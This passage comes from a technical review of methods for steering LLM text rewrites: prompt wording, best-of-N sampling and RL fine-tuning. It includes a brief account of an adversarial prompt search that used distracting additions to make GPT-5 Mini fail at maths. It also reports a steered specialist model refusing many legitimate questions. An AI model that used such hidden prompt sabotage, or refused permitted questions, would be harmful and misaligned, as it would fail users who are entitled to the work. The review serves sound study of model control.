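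Using the residuals to explain side effects has a more basic problem. If a request for harder text reliably makes the output more formal, the regression attributes that rise to the request and removes it from the residual. The residuals are therefore least likely to contain the most regular side effects. A more direct measure would be how much formality rises for each unit of difficulty requested.

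Such effects may also be asymmetric, which a correlation can't show because it is the same in both directions. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours in three open models, changing each by adding a vector to the model's internal state. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, so changing one behaviour could affect another much more than the reverse. The researchers could largely predict the direction of a side effect from the model's internal state before steering it. If rewriting works similarly, much of the entanglement is already in the model before a user writes a prompt.

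## What does a better prompt fix?

Rewording the request takes the fewest resources of the three methods. In the rewriting study, Chang and colleagues tried ten prompt set-ups on Llama 3.1 8B, using the four-property probe and taking one answer per prompt. Some wordings reduced miscalibration, but side effects stayed severe under all ten.

### The ten set-ups

Suppose a user wants a text to be longer, less varied in its vocabulary and more formal, with no change in reading difficulty. The study's prompts would handle that request as follows:

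| Prompt | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Vague | A request that names no property, such as "make it higher-quality" |
| Direct | "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal" |
| Scale | A request that specifies a scale from 1 to 10 |
| Chain of thought | The direct request, plus an order to propose a few concrete edits before writing |
| Instructions only | A list of edits, such as "Reduce the use of contractions", with no property named |
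| Direct plus instructions | The direct request, followed by the list of edits |

The vague prompt serves as a worst case because it doesn't specify what the user wants. Chang and colleagues ran the direct, scale, chain-of-thought and direct-plus-instructions prompts both with and without a negative prompt, for a total of ten prompts. The negative prompt reads "You MUST not change anything else about the other parts of the text" and adds that this applies even if the result sounds awkward. The study uses the direct prompt with the negative prompt by default.

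Adding detailed instructions and removing the negative prompt each lowered miscalibration somewhat. Together, they reduced the median from 0.667 with the default prompt to 0.444. If a user asked for a text three school grades harder, that would be the difference between missing by 2 grades and missing by about 1.3. Orthogonality hardly changed, and its distribution remained heavily skewed towards 1, the worst possible score, whatever the wording of the prompt.

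One reason may be that Chang and colleagues extracted the instructions from Llama 3.1 8B's own chain-of-thought answers, so the advice probably reflects the same habits that cause the side effects. In the paper's example, which uses the request above, the instructions include combining short sentences into longer, more complex ones, which raises the reading grade when it was supposed to stay the same. They also include replacing vague words with more specific ones, which will probably make the vocabulary more varied when the user wanted it less varied.

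Someone who knew the formulas would give different advice, such as repeating key words and keeping sentences at their current length. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about a model's own editing advice but weaker evidence about expert advice. The chain-of-thought prompt also has a smaller flaw, because it contains an instruction not to explain the response followed by an instruction to discuss the edits.

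With side effects this large, reducing miscalibration can increase the total error. Suppose a model's rewrites always drift off at the same angle, with an orthogonality of 0.8. (Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the model in this test, had a median of 0.816.) The further the model moves, the further it drifts sideways, so it gets closest to the requested point by stopping early. Its steering error is lowest, at 0.80 times the requested distance, when it has made 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the requested change, which gives a miscalibration of 0.64. If it continues until miscalibration falls to 0.444, its steering error rises to about 0.86 times the requested distance.

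This calculation assumes that the model undershoots, and medians can't strictly be combined this way. But it suggests that the default prompt's small edits were close to the best possible for a model with such large side effects. That fits Chang and colleagues' finding that, overall, prompts changed the steerability scores only slightly.

### The cost of "change nothing else"

The study's findings about the negative prompt, which directly addresses side effects, seem to conflict. According to the appendix, negative prompting slightly improved the scores, but in the main results, removing it improved miscalibration. Both can be true if the instruction slightly limits side effects and also discourages the edit the user requested.

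Suppose a user wants "My bus didn't come, so I walked home and got soaked" to be much harder to read, with nothing else changed. Replacing "soaked" with "saturated" doesn't change the formality score, but it makes the sentence less difficult than the user asked for. Writing "the cancellation of the scheduled service" raises the difficulty far more, but also makes the sentence much more formal. A model that gives heavy weight to a capitalized "MUST" in the instruction to change nothing else will tend to choose the first kind of edit and stop before the sentence is difficult enough.

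The safest way for a model to avoid changing anything else is to copy its input unchanged. The starting model in the RL experiment sometimes did this, and the prompts that Chang and colleagues print from that experiment include the negative instruction. They didn't report a copying rate without the instruction, so it may not be the cause. If it does encourage copying, some of its apparent benefit is an artefact of how copies are scored on orthogonality.

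The choice depends on which error matters more to the user. Someone polishing a legal letter may prefer an edit that changes too little to one that alters the tone, while someone adapting an article for children needs the large change and can fix the tone afterwards.

### Disagreement about what "much" means

The prompts never define "slightly" or "much", so some miscalibration may be a misunderstanding about what these words mean. Chang and colleagues therefore think Llama 3.3 70B's miscalibration score of 0.353 may be acceptable.

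Llama 3.3 70B received the same ambiguous prompts as Llama 3.1 8B and had about half the miscalibration. Unless the two models interpret "much" very differently, ambiguity accounts for at most about half of the smaller model's miscalibration of 0.667.

The prompt experiments support the same conclusion. Adding a list of edits and dropping the negative prompt together cut miscalibration by a third without defining "slightly" or "much", so at least that third probably came from timid editing. Replacing the vague words with a 1–10 scale brought only minor improvements, but the scale is also ambiguous, because the model still can't know that the top of the formality scale is an F score of 69.1.

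A signed score would help to show whether better prompts can fix miscalibration, because it would separate changes that are too small from changes that are too large. If a model always made a third of the intended change, its miscalibration would be 0.667 on every request, and users could learn to ask for more than they wanted. A model that made far too small a change on one request and far too large a change on the next could have the same median, but no rewording would correct it. The published medians can't distinguish these cases. Another useful test would be to give exact targets that can't be misunderstood, such as "about 600 words".

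### When a second request weakens the first

Researchers can avoid the disagreement over amounts by testing only whether a model puts the amounts in the right order. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) did this in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* with Llama 3.2 11B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B. Their prompts asked for a concept at one of five levels, from 0 (absent) to 4 (as strong as possible). They chose three pairs of concepts that ought to be separable, namely humour and persuasiveness, clarity and politeness, and formality and assertiveness. A person could reasonably want high clarity and low politeness, for example.

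The models wrote arguments, continued stories and turned structured data into prose, with 75 test items for each task. For each item, a model wrote five texts, one for each level of the concept. GPT-4.1 judged which text in each pair had more of the concept, and it saw each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the first text. Labroo and colleagues used these judgements to rank the five texts, then calculated the rank correlation with the intended order. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Swapping two neighbouring texts in a perfect order lowers the correlation to 0.9.

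They then added the second concept of the pair to the prompt. In one condition, its level was the same for all five texts. In the other, they drew its level at random for each text. The effect varied enormously:

| Model and task | Concept | Alone | Second concept fixed | Second concept random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B, stories | Clarity | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 12B, arguments | Clarity | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
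| Llama 11B, data to prose | Humour | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 14B, stories | Humour | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 14B, stories | Clarity | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Adding politeness severely weakened Gemma's control of clarity, and adding persuasiveness had a similar effect on Llama's control of humour. Qwen kept nearly all its control in many cases, but did less well with clarity. For formality and assertiveness in arguments and stories, its correlations were 0.97 to 0.99 when it controlled one concept and at least 0.89 when it controlled two.

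In the worst cases, most of the loss already appears when the prompt asks for a fixed level of the second concept, and random levels usually make it only somewhat worse. If more politeness made a text less clear, random levels of politeness would scramble the order of clarity, but a fixed level would not, because it would affect all five texts alike. The main problem therefore seems to be that the models respond less to the first request once the prompt contains a second, rather than that one concept leaks into the other. Chang and colleagues' main probe asks for three changes at once, so some of its error may have the same cause.

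Labroo and colleagues suggest that larger or more heavily instruction-tuned models keep concepts apart better. Size alone can't explain the differences, since Gemma 12B is barely larger than Llama 11B but usually did far better. They tested no model above 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the large models that most people use.

Rank correlation can't detect overshoot. If a user asks for five levels of humour and the model returns five outrageously funny texts, each slightly funnier than the last, the correlation is 1. A model can therefore have a near-perfect correlation for a concept and still be badly miscalibrated. A near-perfect correlation does rule out erratic miscalibration, where asking for more produces less. Users could learn to correct the kind that remains.

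### Turning up the strength of a prompt

Two evaluations from the July 2026 ACL conference also found limits to fine control. In one of them, *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2026) made four models express emotions and personality traits by prompting, fine-tuning and changing their internal activations. Prompting worked consistently but offered limited control over intensity. Adding vectors to the activations controlled intensity more finely but slightly reduced output quality.

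The steered models also changed in ways that have little to do with mood. Steering toward joy made them less robust against false claims and less careful about privacy. Steering toward anger made them more toxic but less likely to leak information. A score that rates each property separately, like the rewriting study's, would miss such effects unless it included an axis for them.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tested control of language features, sentiment and personality at three levels of detail: what to express, how to express it, and how to put that into concrete text. Control often weakened at the finer levels. This is only indirect evidence about miscalibration, because the levels describe how specific a request is, not how large a change it asks for. The finding also covers steering methods in general.

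Words such as "slightly" and "much" are the only strength setting an ordinary prompt has. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, add a numerical one with a technique called contrastive decoding. For every token, a program runs the model twice. One run uses the custom system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that come before the user's message. The other uses a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". The program then combines the two sets of logits, the raw scores that the model assigns to each possible next token:

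combined score = *z*_custom + α × (*z*_custom − *z*_default)

When α is 0, this is ordinary prompting. Larger values exaggerate whatever the custom prompt changed. Suppose "soaked" and "saturated" are equally likely under the default prompt, and a prompt to write like a child makes "soaked" twice as likely as "saturated". The odds in favour of "soaked" are then 2 to 1 when α is 0, 4 to 1 when it is 1, and 8 to 1 when it is 2.

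The technique reduced miscalibration in a test of reading level. Dong and colleagues asked models to write like people aged 6, 12, 18 and 25 and measured the distance from a target grade for each age. For Qwen2.5 14B, the average distance fell from 3.36 grades to 2.09 at α = 1 and to 1.78 at α = 2. Llama 3.1 8B, the model from the prompt experiments above, started closer to the targets and improved less, from 1.66 grades to 1.39. For Qwen2.5 32B, the distance was smallest at α = 1 and slightly larger at α = 2, so increasing the strength doesn't always reduce miscalibration.

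Side effects grew with the strength, α. In another test, the system prompt made Llama 3.1 8B a specialist, such as a medical assistant, that should refuse questions outside its field. Raising α from 0 to 2 increased its refusals of ordinary off-topic questions from 18% to 81%, but the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 99% to 44%. The paper's text describes acceptance as stable, which its results contradict. In a third test, the model played a student who is good at mathematics, and its accuracy dropped from 83.5% to 65.5%.

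A plausible explanation for these losses is that α amplifies every difference between the two prompts. A prompt for a medical assistant, for example, differs from the default in its subject, but it is also more restrictive in general. When Dong and colleagues replaced the default with a description of the exact behaviour to avoid, an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role, most of the side effect disappeared. With α at 2, the model still accepted 97% of legitimate questions and refused 55% of off-topic ones, a smaller improvement in refusals than with the default prompt.

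Contrastive decoding roughly doubles the computation for each answer. It also requires access to the model's logits, so someone with only a chat window can't use it.

### Searching for a prompt automatically

The case for prompting is stronger when a program searches for the wording, because small differences can matter a good deal. When Dong and colleagues wrote the same IFEval constraints in five ways, one model's strict accuracy ranged from 57% to 64%. A program can try thousands of wordings, which nobody can do by hand, although users who keep rewording a prompt after each disappointing answer are doing a small version of the same search.

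*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for better prompts in a loop. It starts with a simple prompt and tries it on a few tasks. A language model then reads the prompt, the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, identifies what went wrong, and proposes a revised prompt. If the revision scores better on those tasks, the program adds it to a pool and tests it on a larger set. It picks the next prompt to revise at random from those in the pool with the best score on at least one task, so that it doesn't keep revising a single prompt that has stopped improving.

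Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, on six benchmarks with Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (scored attempts at a task) per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average.

| Benchmark | Starting score | After RL | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
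| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average of all six | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat RL on every benchmark except AIME. You can also move its prompts to another model, which you can't do with trained weights. The prompts GEPA found for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. These results are evidence that prompting isn't generally the weaker method. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because GEPA received written feedback along with the scores, while RL learned from the scores alone.

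On IFBench, the benchmark closest to steerability, GEPA gained only 1.7 points, its smallest gain on the six benchmarks. A variant that merges parts of different prompts scored 28.2, well below the starting prompt's score. The large gains came on tasks where the original prompt lacked useful information. On HotpotQA, for instance, the starting prompt only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini added that the second search should look for documents the first had missed.

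Rewriting prompts also leave out useful information about how the study measures formality and difficulty. A prompt search that used steering error as its score could give concrete feedback, such as that the reading grade rose by seven because the words got longer. It might arrive at advice like "use short nouns and keep the sentences brief", which "The lack of a bus led to a walk home in the rain" follows. The model might still miss the target with this advice, because it would have to balance syllables, sentence lengths and word classes as it wrote.

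Agrawal and colleagues' main results cover task scores, numbers of rollouts and prompt lengths, but not unrequested changes, so they don't settle the question of side effects. A search that rewards only the task score doesn't penalize such changes.

Another of their experiments shows how large a prompt's unintended effects can be. They reversed the goal and used GEPA to search for harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The resulting prompt kept the original task and answer format but added facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer.

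Chang and colleagues define prompt engineering as a search for the wording with the lowest steering error, but they compare only a few templates and don't optimize any of them to reduce that error. Their results show that following common prompting advice leaves side effects largely unchanged. An optimized prompt might do better, but neither study tested one on rewriting.

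## What does choosing the best of many answers fix?

Best-of-N sampling reduced both steering error and side effects in the rewriting study, while rewording the prompt barely changed either. But the gains came slowly, large errors remained, and the method relied on an exact score that ordinary users don't have.

### The procedure

Chang and colleagues kept Llama 3.1 8B, the default prompt and the four-property probe. For each of the 2,048 requests, a program took these steps:

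1. Draw N rewrites of the source text, with N set to 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128.
2. Compute the steering error of each rewrite.
3. Return the rewrite with the lowest error.

The drafts have to differ, so the program can't always pick the most likely token. Chang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, and added two adjustments.

The first is a min-p cutoff of 0.2, which discards any token less than a fifth as likely as the top one. Suppose the next word is "soaked" with probability 50%, "drenched" with 20% and "saturated" with 8%. A fifth of 50% is 10%, so "saturated" can't appear at this point in any draft.

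The second is a frequency penalty of 0.1, which lowers a token's raw score by 0.1 for each time it has already appeared. This discourages repetitive loops, but the penalty adds up in long texts. After 30 uses of "the", it divides the odds of another one, relative to an unused word, by about 20. It may therefore push long rewrites towards a more varied vocabulary and fewer articles, even when the user asked for neither.

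The single-answer baseline didn't use these settings, because the model picked the most likely token at each step. Going from one answer to best-of-4 therefore changes the sampling as well as adding a selection step. A single random draft with the same settings would have been a cleaner baseline.

### How many drafts a rare answer takes

Suppose each draft independently has a probability *p* of being good enough. A draft fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all N fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so

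P(at least one good draft) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is 2%, four drafts include a good one 8% of the time, and 128 drafts do so 92% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 149 drafts, because N has to be at least log 0.05 / log 0.98 ≈ 148.3.

A program that stops at the first good draft can succeed as often as best-of-N with fewer drafts on average. Beirami and colleagues call this variant rewind-and-repeat and show that it takes an average of 1/*p* drafts, where *p* is the chance that a draft is good, or 50 drafts when *p* is 2%. With a limit of 128 drafts, it would still succeed 92% of the time but would use only about 46 on average. However, it has to wait for each draft's score before continuing, whereas best-of-N can produce all its drafts at once.

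The formula overestimates the success rate when some requests are harder than others. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting the average *p* into it gives an upper bound on the success rate across requests. For example, if *p* is 3.9% for half the requests and 0.1% for the other half, the average is 2%, but 128 drafts succeed on only about 56% of requests, because nearly all the easy ones succeed and most of the hard ones fail.

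This also changes how quickly extra drafts lower the failure rate. When every request has a *p* of 2%, about 34 more drafts halve the failure rate, no matter how many the program has already drawn. When difficulty varies widely between requests, each halving can instead require multiplying the number of drafts. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites experiments with this pattern, in which the share of problems solved by at least one sample rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples.

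### How far selection moves the distribution

To see how far best-of-N moves the distribution of answers that the user receives, rank all possible answers from worst to best and let *u* be the share of single drafts that score no better than a given answer. For one random draft, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N drafts, its probability density is N*u*ᴺ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence from the starting distribution is then

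KL = ∫₀¹ N*u*ᴺ⁻¹ log(N*u*ᴺ⁻¹) d*u* = log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms. Many researchers used this formula as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, because the calculation assumes that no two drafts are ever the same. It is loose when a few answers are very likely. With two equally likely outputs, for instance, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with N.

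They also proved that the best of N drafts beats a single new draft at most N/(N + 1) of the time. The following table gives both limits, along with the chance of finding an answer that has a 2% probability per draft:

| N | Chance of a good draft (*p* = 2%) | Upper bound on KL divergence | Highest possible win rate against one draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 0.64 | 80% |
| 8 | 15% | 1.20 | 89% |
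| 16 | 28% | 1.84 | 94% |
| 32 | 48% | 2.50 | 97% |
| 64 | 73% | 3.17 | 98% |
| 128 | 92% | 3.86 | 99% |

Best-of-N also can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it was, because the program can only return an answer that appears among the N drafts. This makes it a fairly conservative method. Beirami and colleagues note that a small KL divergence from the original model implies that the model largely keeps its other abilities.

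A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee small side effects. If half of a model's drafts are chatty and half are stiff, always choosing a stiff one produces a KL divergence of at most 0.69 nats, but it could make the text much more formal.

The bound on KL divergence grows with the logarithm of N, so moving far from the original model takes a very large number of drafts. A KL divergence of 10 would take at least 60,000 per request. RL can move a model that far during training, and the trained model then generates only one answer per request. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-N approaches the best possible solution to RL with a limit on KL divergence as the outputs get longer.

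### Results on the rewriting probe

With four drafts, Llama 3.1 8B had a median steering error of 0.404, lower than any model had with a single answer. The lowest single-answer median was GPT-4.1's, at 0.429. Llama 3.1 8B's median orthogonality with four drafts was 0.673, compared with 0.718 for Llama 3.3 70B, the best model on that measure with a single answer.

GPT-4.1 had only one attempt and no selector, so this result doesn't mean that the small model rewrites better. GPT-4.1 would probably improve with four drafts too.

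Beyond four drafts, each doubling of N lowered the median steering error by at most 0.031. Going from 4 to 128 drafts takes five doublings, so the total gain was at most 0.155, and the median error for best-of-128 was at least about 0.25. Returning every text unchanged gives an error of about 0.67. Even with 128 drafts and a perfect selector, the median error was therefore more than a third of the error from not rewriting at all.

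The program picks the rewrite with the lowest total error, whatever its side effects, so the lower orthogonality wasn't guaranteed. In the earlier example of a request for harder text, the bold rewrite had a steering error of 0.36 and the timid one 0.32. Best-of-N would return the timid one, although it scores worse on both miscalibration and orthogonality. On the probe, side effects did fall along with the total error, but an orthogonality of 0.673 still means the typical rewrite moved about 42 degrees away from the requested direction.

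At every N, at least 2,046 of the 2,048 selected rewrites passed the check for unrelated or broken output.

Chang and colleagues conclude that better answers exist in the model's distribution but are rare. The evidence that they exist is solid. The prompt and weights were unchanged, so a small model that drifts badly in its default answer can also write one that drifts less.

The slow gains support the second part. Half the time, the best of N drafts is in the top 1 − 0.5^(1/N) of all the drafts the model could write for that request. That is about the top one in six for N = 4 and the top one in 185 for N = 128. On a typical request, roughly one draft in 185 gets within 0.25 of the target.

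A draft is less likely to match a request by chance when the request involves several properties. If one draft in five were close enough on any single property, and four properties varied independently, only one in 625 would be close enough on all four. A set of 128 drafts would include such a draft less than a fifth of the time. Good drafts are probably even rarer when the request combines properties that tend not to occur together.

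The experiment does not show whether the model can produce a fully accurate rewrite. The remaining error might mean that no such rewrite exists for some requests, that 128 drafts were too few, or that the min-p cutoff removed the words a good rewrite needed.

With a model of this size, generating one answer to every prompt took about 30 GPU-minutes. Best-of-128 took up to 8 GPU-hours, which is 16 times as much GPU time for 128 times as many drafts, because servers can process many drafts of the same prompt together. The largest models that Chang and colleagues ran themselves took about 4 GPU-hours to generate one answer per prompt. Four drafts from the small model should take no more than half of that, so best-of-4 is a good use of GPU time if a reliable score is available.

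### Choosing without the exact score

The program chose each rewrite with the same formula that Chang and colleagues then used to judge it. It also had the exact coordinates of the target, which the prompt described only in words such as "slightly" and "much". This is a reasonable way to find out what the model can produce, but it overstates what a person would get from asking for 128 drafts.

A user without the formulas would have to read the drafts instead. That is practical for four drafts, but 128 rewrites of a 500-word text add up to 64,000 words, about the length of a short novel.

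Choosing the best answer is easier when a program can check what the user needs. For example, a teacher who needs a 300-word text at a sixth-grade reading level can have a program check each draft's length and reading level. The program wouldn't measure tone unless it also scored formality, so the teacher might still want to read the best few drafts.

In other tasks, too, finding a good answer is easier than recognizing it. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers by Llama 3.2 1B to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct on 88% of the problems. The most common answer was correct on only 45%, and this figure had nearly stopped rising after 64 answers per problem. When the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, generating more answers only makes that answer more likely to be chosen.

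Voting doesn't work for rewriting, because two drafts of several hundred words will rarely match. The evidence for asking the model to choose instead is discouraging. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested seven ways to improve small models' reasoning without training, and compared each with sampling repeatedly and taking the most common answer. None did better than the vote for the same number of tokens, and six comparisons were significantly worse. A learned score can also be wrong often enough that more drafts make the result worse. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which this happened beyond 16 drafts.

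### When the drafts are too alike

Best-of-N depends on differences between drafts, so it can't remove a side effect that nearly every draft shares. Suppose that requests for harder text make a model's drafts more formal by 0.3 on average, and that this drift is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a program picks the draft with the least drift, the chosen draft's average drift falls to about 0.20 with four drafts and 0.04 with 128. If the standard deviation is 0.05, it falls to about 0.25 and 0.17.

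Instruction-tuned models produce less varied answers than base models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this in 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each version wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The researchers estimated how many distinct meanings the 16 answers contained, with 1 meaning that all the answers are alike. The base model averaged about 3.4 and the fully trained versions about 1.8. For stories, the number fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a judge model preferred the trained versions' stories more than 97% of the time.

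Models with less varied answers gained less from sampling more of them. On school mathematics problems, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and that of one fully trained version by only 0.4 points. Much of that gap exists because the trained version was already right 93% of the time. Two versions that both scored about 49% on algebra problems make a fairer comparison. The one with twice as much diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

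These results may not fully apply to rewriting. Drafts of a rewrite should all have the same meaning, so similarity in meaning is not a problem. They need to differ in wording, and Karouzos and colleagues found that variety of wording stayed the same or increased with training. But varied wording doesn't guarantee varied style. "The passenger completed the journey on foot" and "the traveller proceeded home by walking" share few words, yet both are stiff. The most relevant measure would be how widely a model's drafts for one request spread in goal-space.

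Changing the sampling settings is a limited way to get more variety. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, took half-finished answers, tried many possible next tokens, let the model complete each version, and had a judge model decide whether the result made sense. The 14 models they studied concentrated probability on a few good tokens and ranked the other good tokens among bad ones. Raising the temperature therefore makes bad tokens more likely along with the rarer good ones. A cutoff such as min-p excludes good tokens or admits bad ones, wherever it is set.

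Such losses compound over a text. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 points, only about 12% of the good texts remain possible. The cutoff of 0.2 in the rewriting study probably kept the drafts fluent but also excluded some unusual, accurate ones.

Larger models won't necessarily benefit more from extra drafts. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that diversity of meaning fell as instruction-tuned models got larger, but not as base models did. Diversity also fell as the number of training examples rose. Chang and colleagues tested best-of-N only on an 8-billion-parameter model. A larger model might start from a better first draft and then improve less each time the number of drafts doubles.

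Researchers haven't settled which stage of training makes a model's outputs less varied. In the Olmo models, most of the loss of diversity came from imitating example answers and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. RL applied directly to the base model kept 93% of the diversity, but the resulting models performed much worse. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) points out that studies disagree even on whether GRPO makes outputs more or less varied.

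*QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), one of two recent proposals for getting more out of each sample, replaces independent samples with coordinated ones. A program normally uses a random number to pick each token. Independent random numbers tend to clump, so many samples turn out alike. *QuasiMoTTo* spreads the numbers out evenly, while each sample on its own still follows the model's distribution. If two outputs are equally likely, two independent samples are the same half the time, while two evenly spread samples always give one of each. In the paper's tests, the method needed 25–47% fewer samples for the same chance of including a correct answer. At that rate, 68 to 96 coordinated samples could replace 128 independent ones.

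The other proposal, from *The Best of N Worlds* (2025), is to train the model for the best score among several answers, which encourages it to keep producing different ones. According to the paper, RL that improves a model's first answer often reduces variety, so the model gains less from repeated sampling.

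## What does reinforcement learning fix?

In the rewriting study, RL fine-tuning reduced steering error by 60% and miscalibration by 70%, with the trained model writing only one answer per request. Best-of-128 reduced both errors by only about 30%, and it needed 128 drafts and an exact score. Side effects hardly changed with RL, and they made up about the same share of the model's movement after training as before.

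Chang and colleagues ran this comparison on a narrower test than the one they used for prompts and the main best-of-N results. It covers only reading difficulty and formality, and each request changes one property instead of three. They chose it as a simple setting for studying side effects because the two properties are different in principle but probably correlated in real writing.

### The training loop

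The model in training is Llama 3.1 8B. For each request in the training set, a program takes these steps:

1. Sample 64 rewrites of the source text from the current model, with the same settings as for best-of-N.
2. Compute the steering error of each rewrite and use its negative as the reward.
3. Compare each reward with the average for the group.
4. Keep the eight best and eight worst rewrites, and discard the other 48.
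5. After every four requests, adjust the weights so that the better rewrites become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

One pass through the 3,072 training requests takes 768 updates and about 197,000 rewrites.

The comparison in step 3 matters because some requests are harder than others. If all 64 rewrites of a difficult text miss the target by 0.4 or more, every reward is poor, but some rewrites are still better than others. The program therefore measures each rewrite against the other 63:

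advantage = own reward − average reward of the other rewrites

Suppose there are only four rewrites, with steering errors of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. The first rewrite's error is 0.27 lower than the average of the others, so its advantage is 0.27 and training makes it more likely. The second's error equals the average of the others, so its advantage is 0. The last two each have an advantage of −0.13, so training makes them less likely.

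*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) explains that GRPO, the RL algorithm that Agrawal and colleagues compared with prompt search, also samples a group of answers and uses the group's average reward, but divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This division magnifies small differences when all the answers are similar. Chang and colleagues leave the rewards on their original scale, so a group of nearly equal rewrites has little effect on the weights.

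Step 4 keeps the best and worst rewrites in the group, which are the most informative because they contrast clearly. Rewrites in the middle have advantages near 0 and would barely change the weights.

Two further terms affect how far training moves the model. One is the KL penalty, which discourages movement away from the starting model. The other is a margin term, which compares pairs of rewrites, one from the best eight and one from the worst eight. It penalizes the square of

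(change in the log-odds of the better rewrite over the worse one) − (difference in reward) / τ

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two rewrites' probabilities, and Chang and colleagues set the scale τ to 1. If one rewrite's steering error is 0.3 lower than the other's, the odds in its favour should therefore rise by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35. The term penalises both smaller and larger rises. It uses the exact difference in steering error, whereas ordinary training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers ignores how much better the preferred one is.

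The margin term may restrain training more than the KL penalty does. Chang and colleagues set the strength of the KL penalty, β, to only 0.01. If that penalty were the only restraint, the exact RL solution would turn a reward difference of 0.3 between two responses into an e^30-fold (about ten-trillion-fold) increase in the odds of the higher-reward response over the other.

The program also weights each source text's contribution so that rare kinds of text count for more, using the same weights that spread the probe's sources over goal-space. Without them, the model would learn mainly from the most common combinations of difficulty and formality.

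Finally, the training uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. It adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. Chang and colleagues use thin matrices of width 256. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a common size in Llama 3.1 8B, this means training 2.1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million.

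### Results on the two-property probe

The test set has 1,024 requests based on 64 source texts that the model did not see in training. These texts come from the same collections as the training texts, although the random draw included no television recaps. The prompts follow the same template as in training, so the test measures how well the training carries over to new texts, but not to new wordings of the request.

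Chang and colleagues report means for this test, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Set-up | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one answer | 0.300 (0.150) | 0.986 (0.464) | 0.147 (0.328) |
| Starting model, best-of-128 | 0.210 (0.168) | 0.683 (0.539) | 0.121 (0.283) |
| RL, reward for miscalibration only | 0.210 (0.138) | 0.542 (0.429) | 0.366 (0.395) |
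| RL, reward for orthogonality only | 0.386 (0.248) | 1.463 (1.004) | 0.025 (0.134) |
| RL, reward for full steering error | 0.119 (0.135) | 0.294 (0.391) | 0.160 (0.292) |

(One version of the preprint gives the starting model's steering error as 0.210, apparently repeated from the row below.)

The starting model did very badly, with rewrites only slightly closer to the target than the original texts. Its steering error was 0.300 and its miscalibration was 0.986. If the sources are evenly spread, returning every text unchanged would give a steering error of about 0.35, ignoring the bins, and a miscalibration of exactly 1.

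After training, the average miss was 0.119, equivalent to 1.2 school grades or 3.4 points on the formality scale. Miscalibration fell from 0.986 to 0.294. For a user who wants a text three grades harder, that reduces the miss from almost the full three grades to about 0.9 grades.

Some of that improvement probably comes from learning what the prompts mean. In the study, "more formal" means a rise of roughly 6 to 14 points on the formality scale, but the starting model is given only the phrase, which doesn't specify that range. The trained model has been rewarded according to this convention on many thousands of rewrites. This helps users who share the convention, but those with a different idea of "much more formal" would benefit less.

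Best-of-128 had the same information in another form, because its selector had access to the exact target for every request. Its steering error was still nearly twice that of the trained model. Chang and colleagues write that the trained model "rivals" best-of-128, which understates how well the trained model did on total error and miscalibration.

For side effects, the order is reversed. Mean orthogonality, where lower is better, was 0.160 after training, compared with 0.147 for the starting model and 0.121 for best-of-128. The paper's text gives 0.121 as the trained model's score, but its table lists that figure for best-of-128. The table is almost certainly right, because the same sentence in the text describes the trained model as lagging behind the starting model, and a score of 0.121 would put it ahead.

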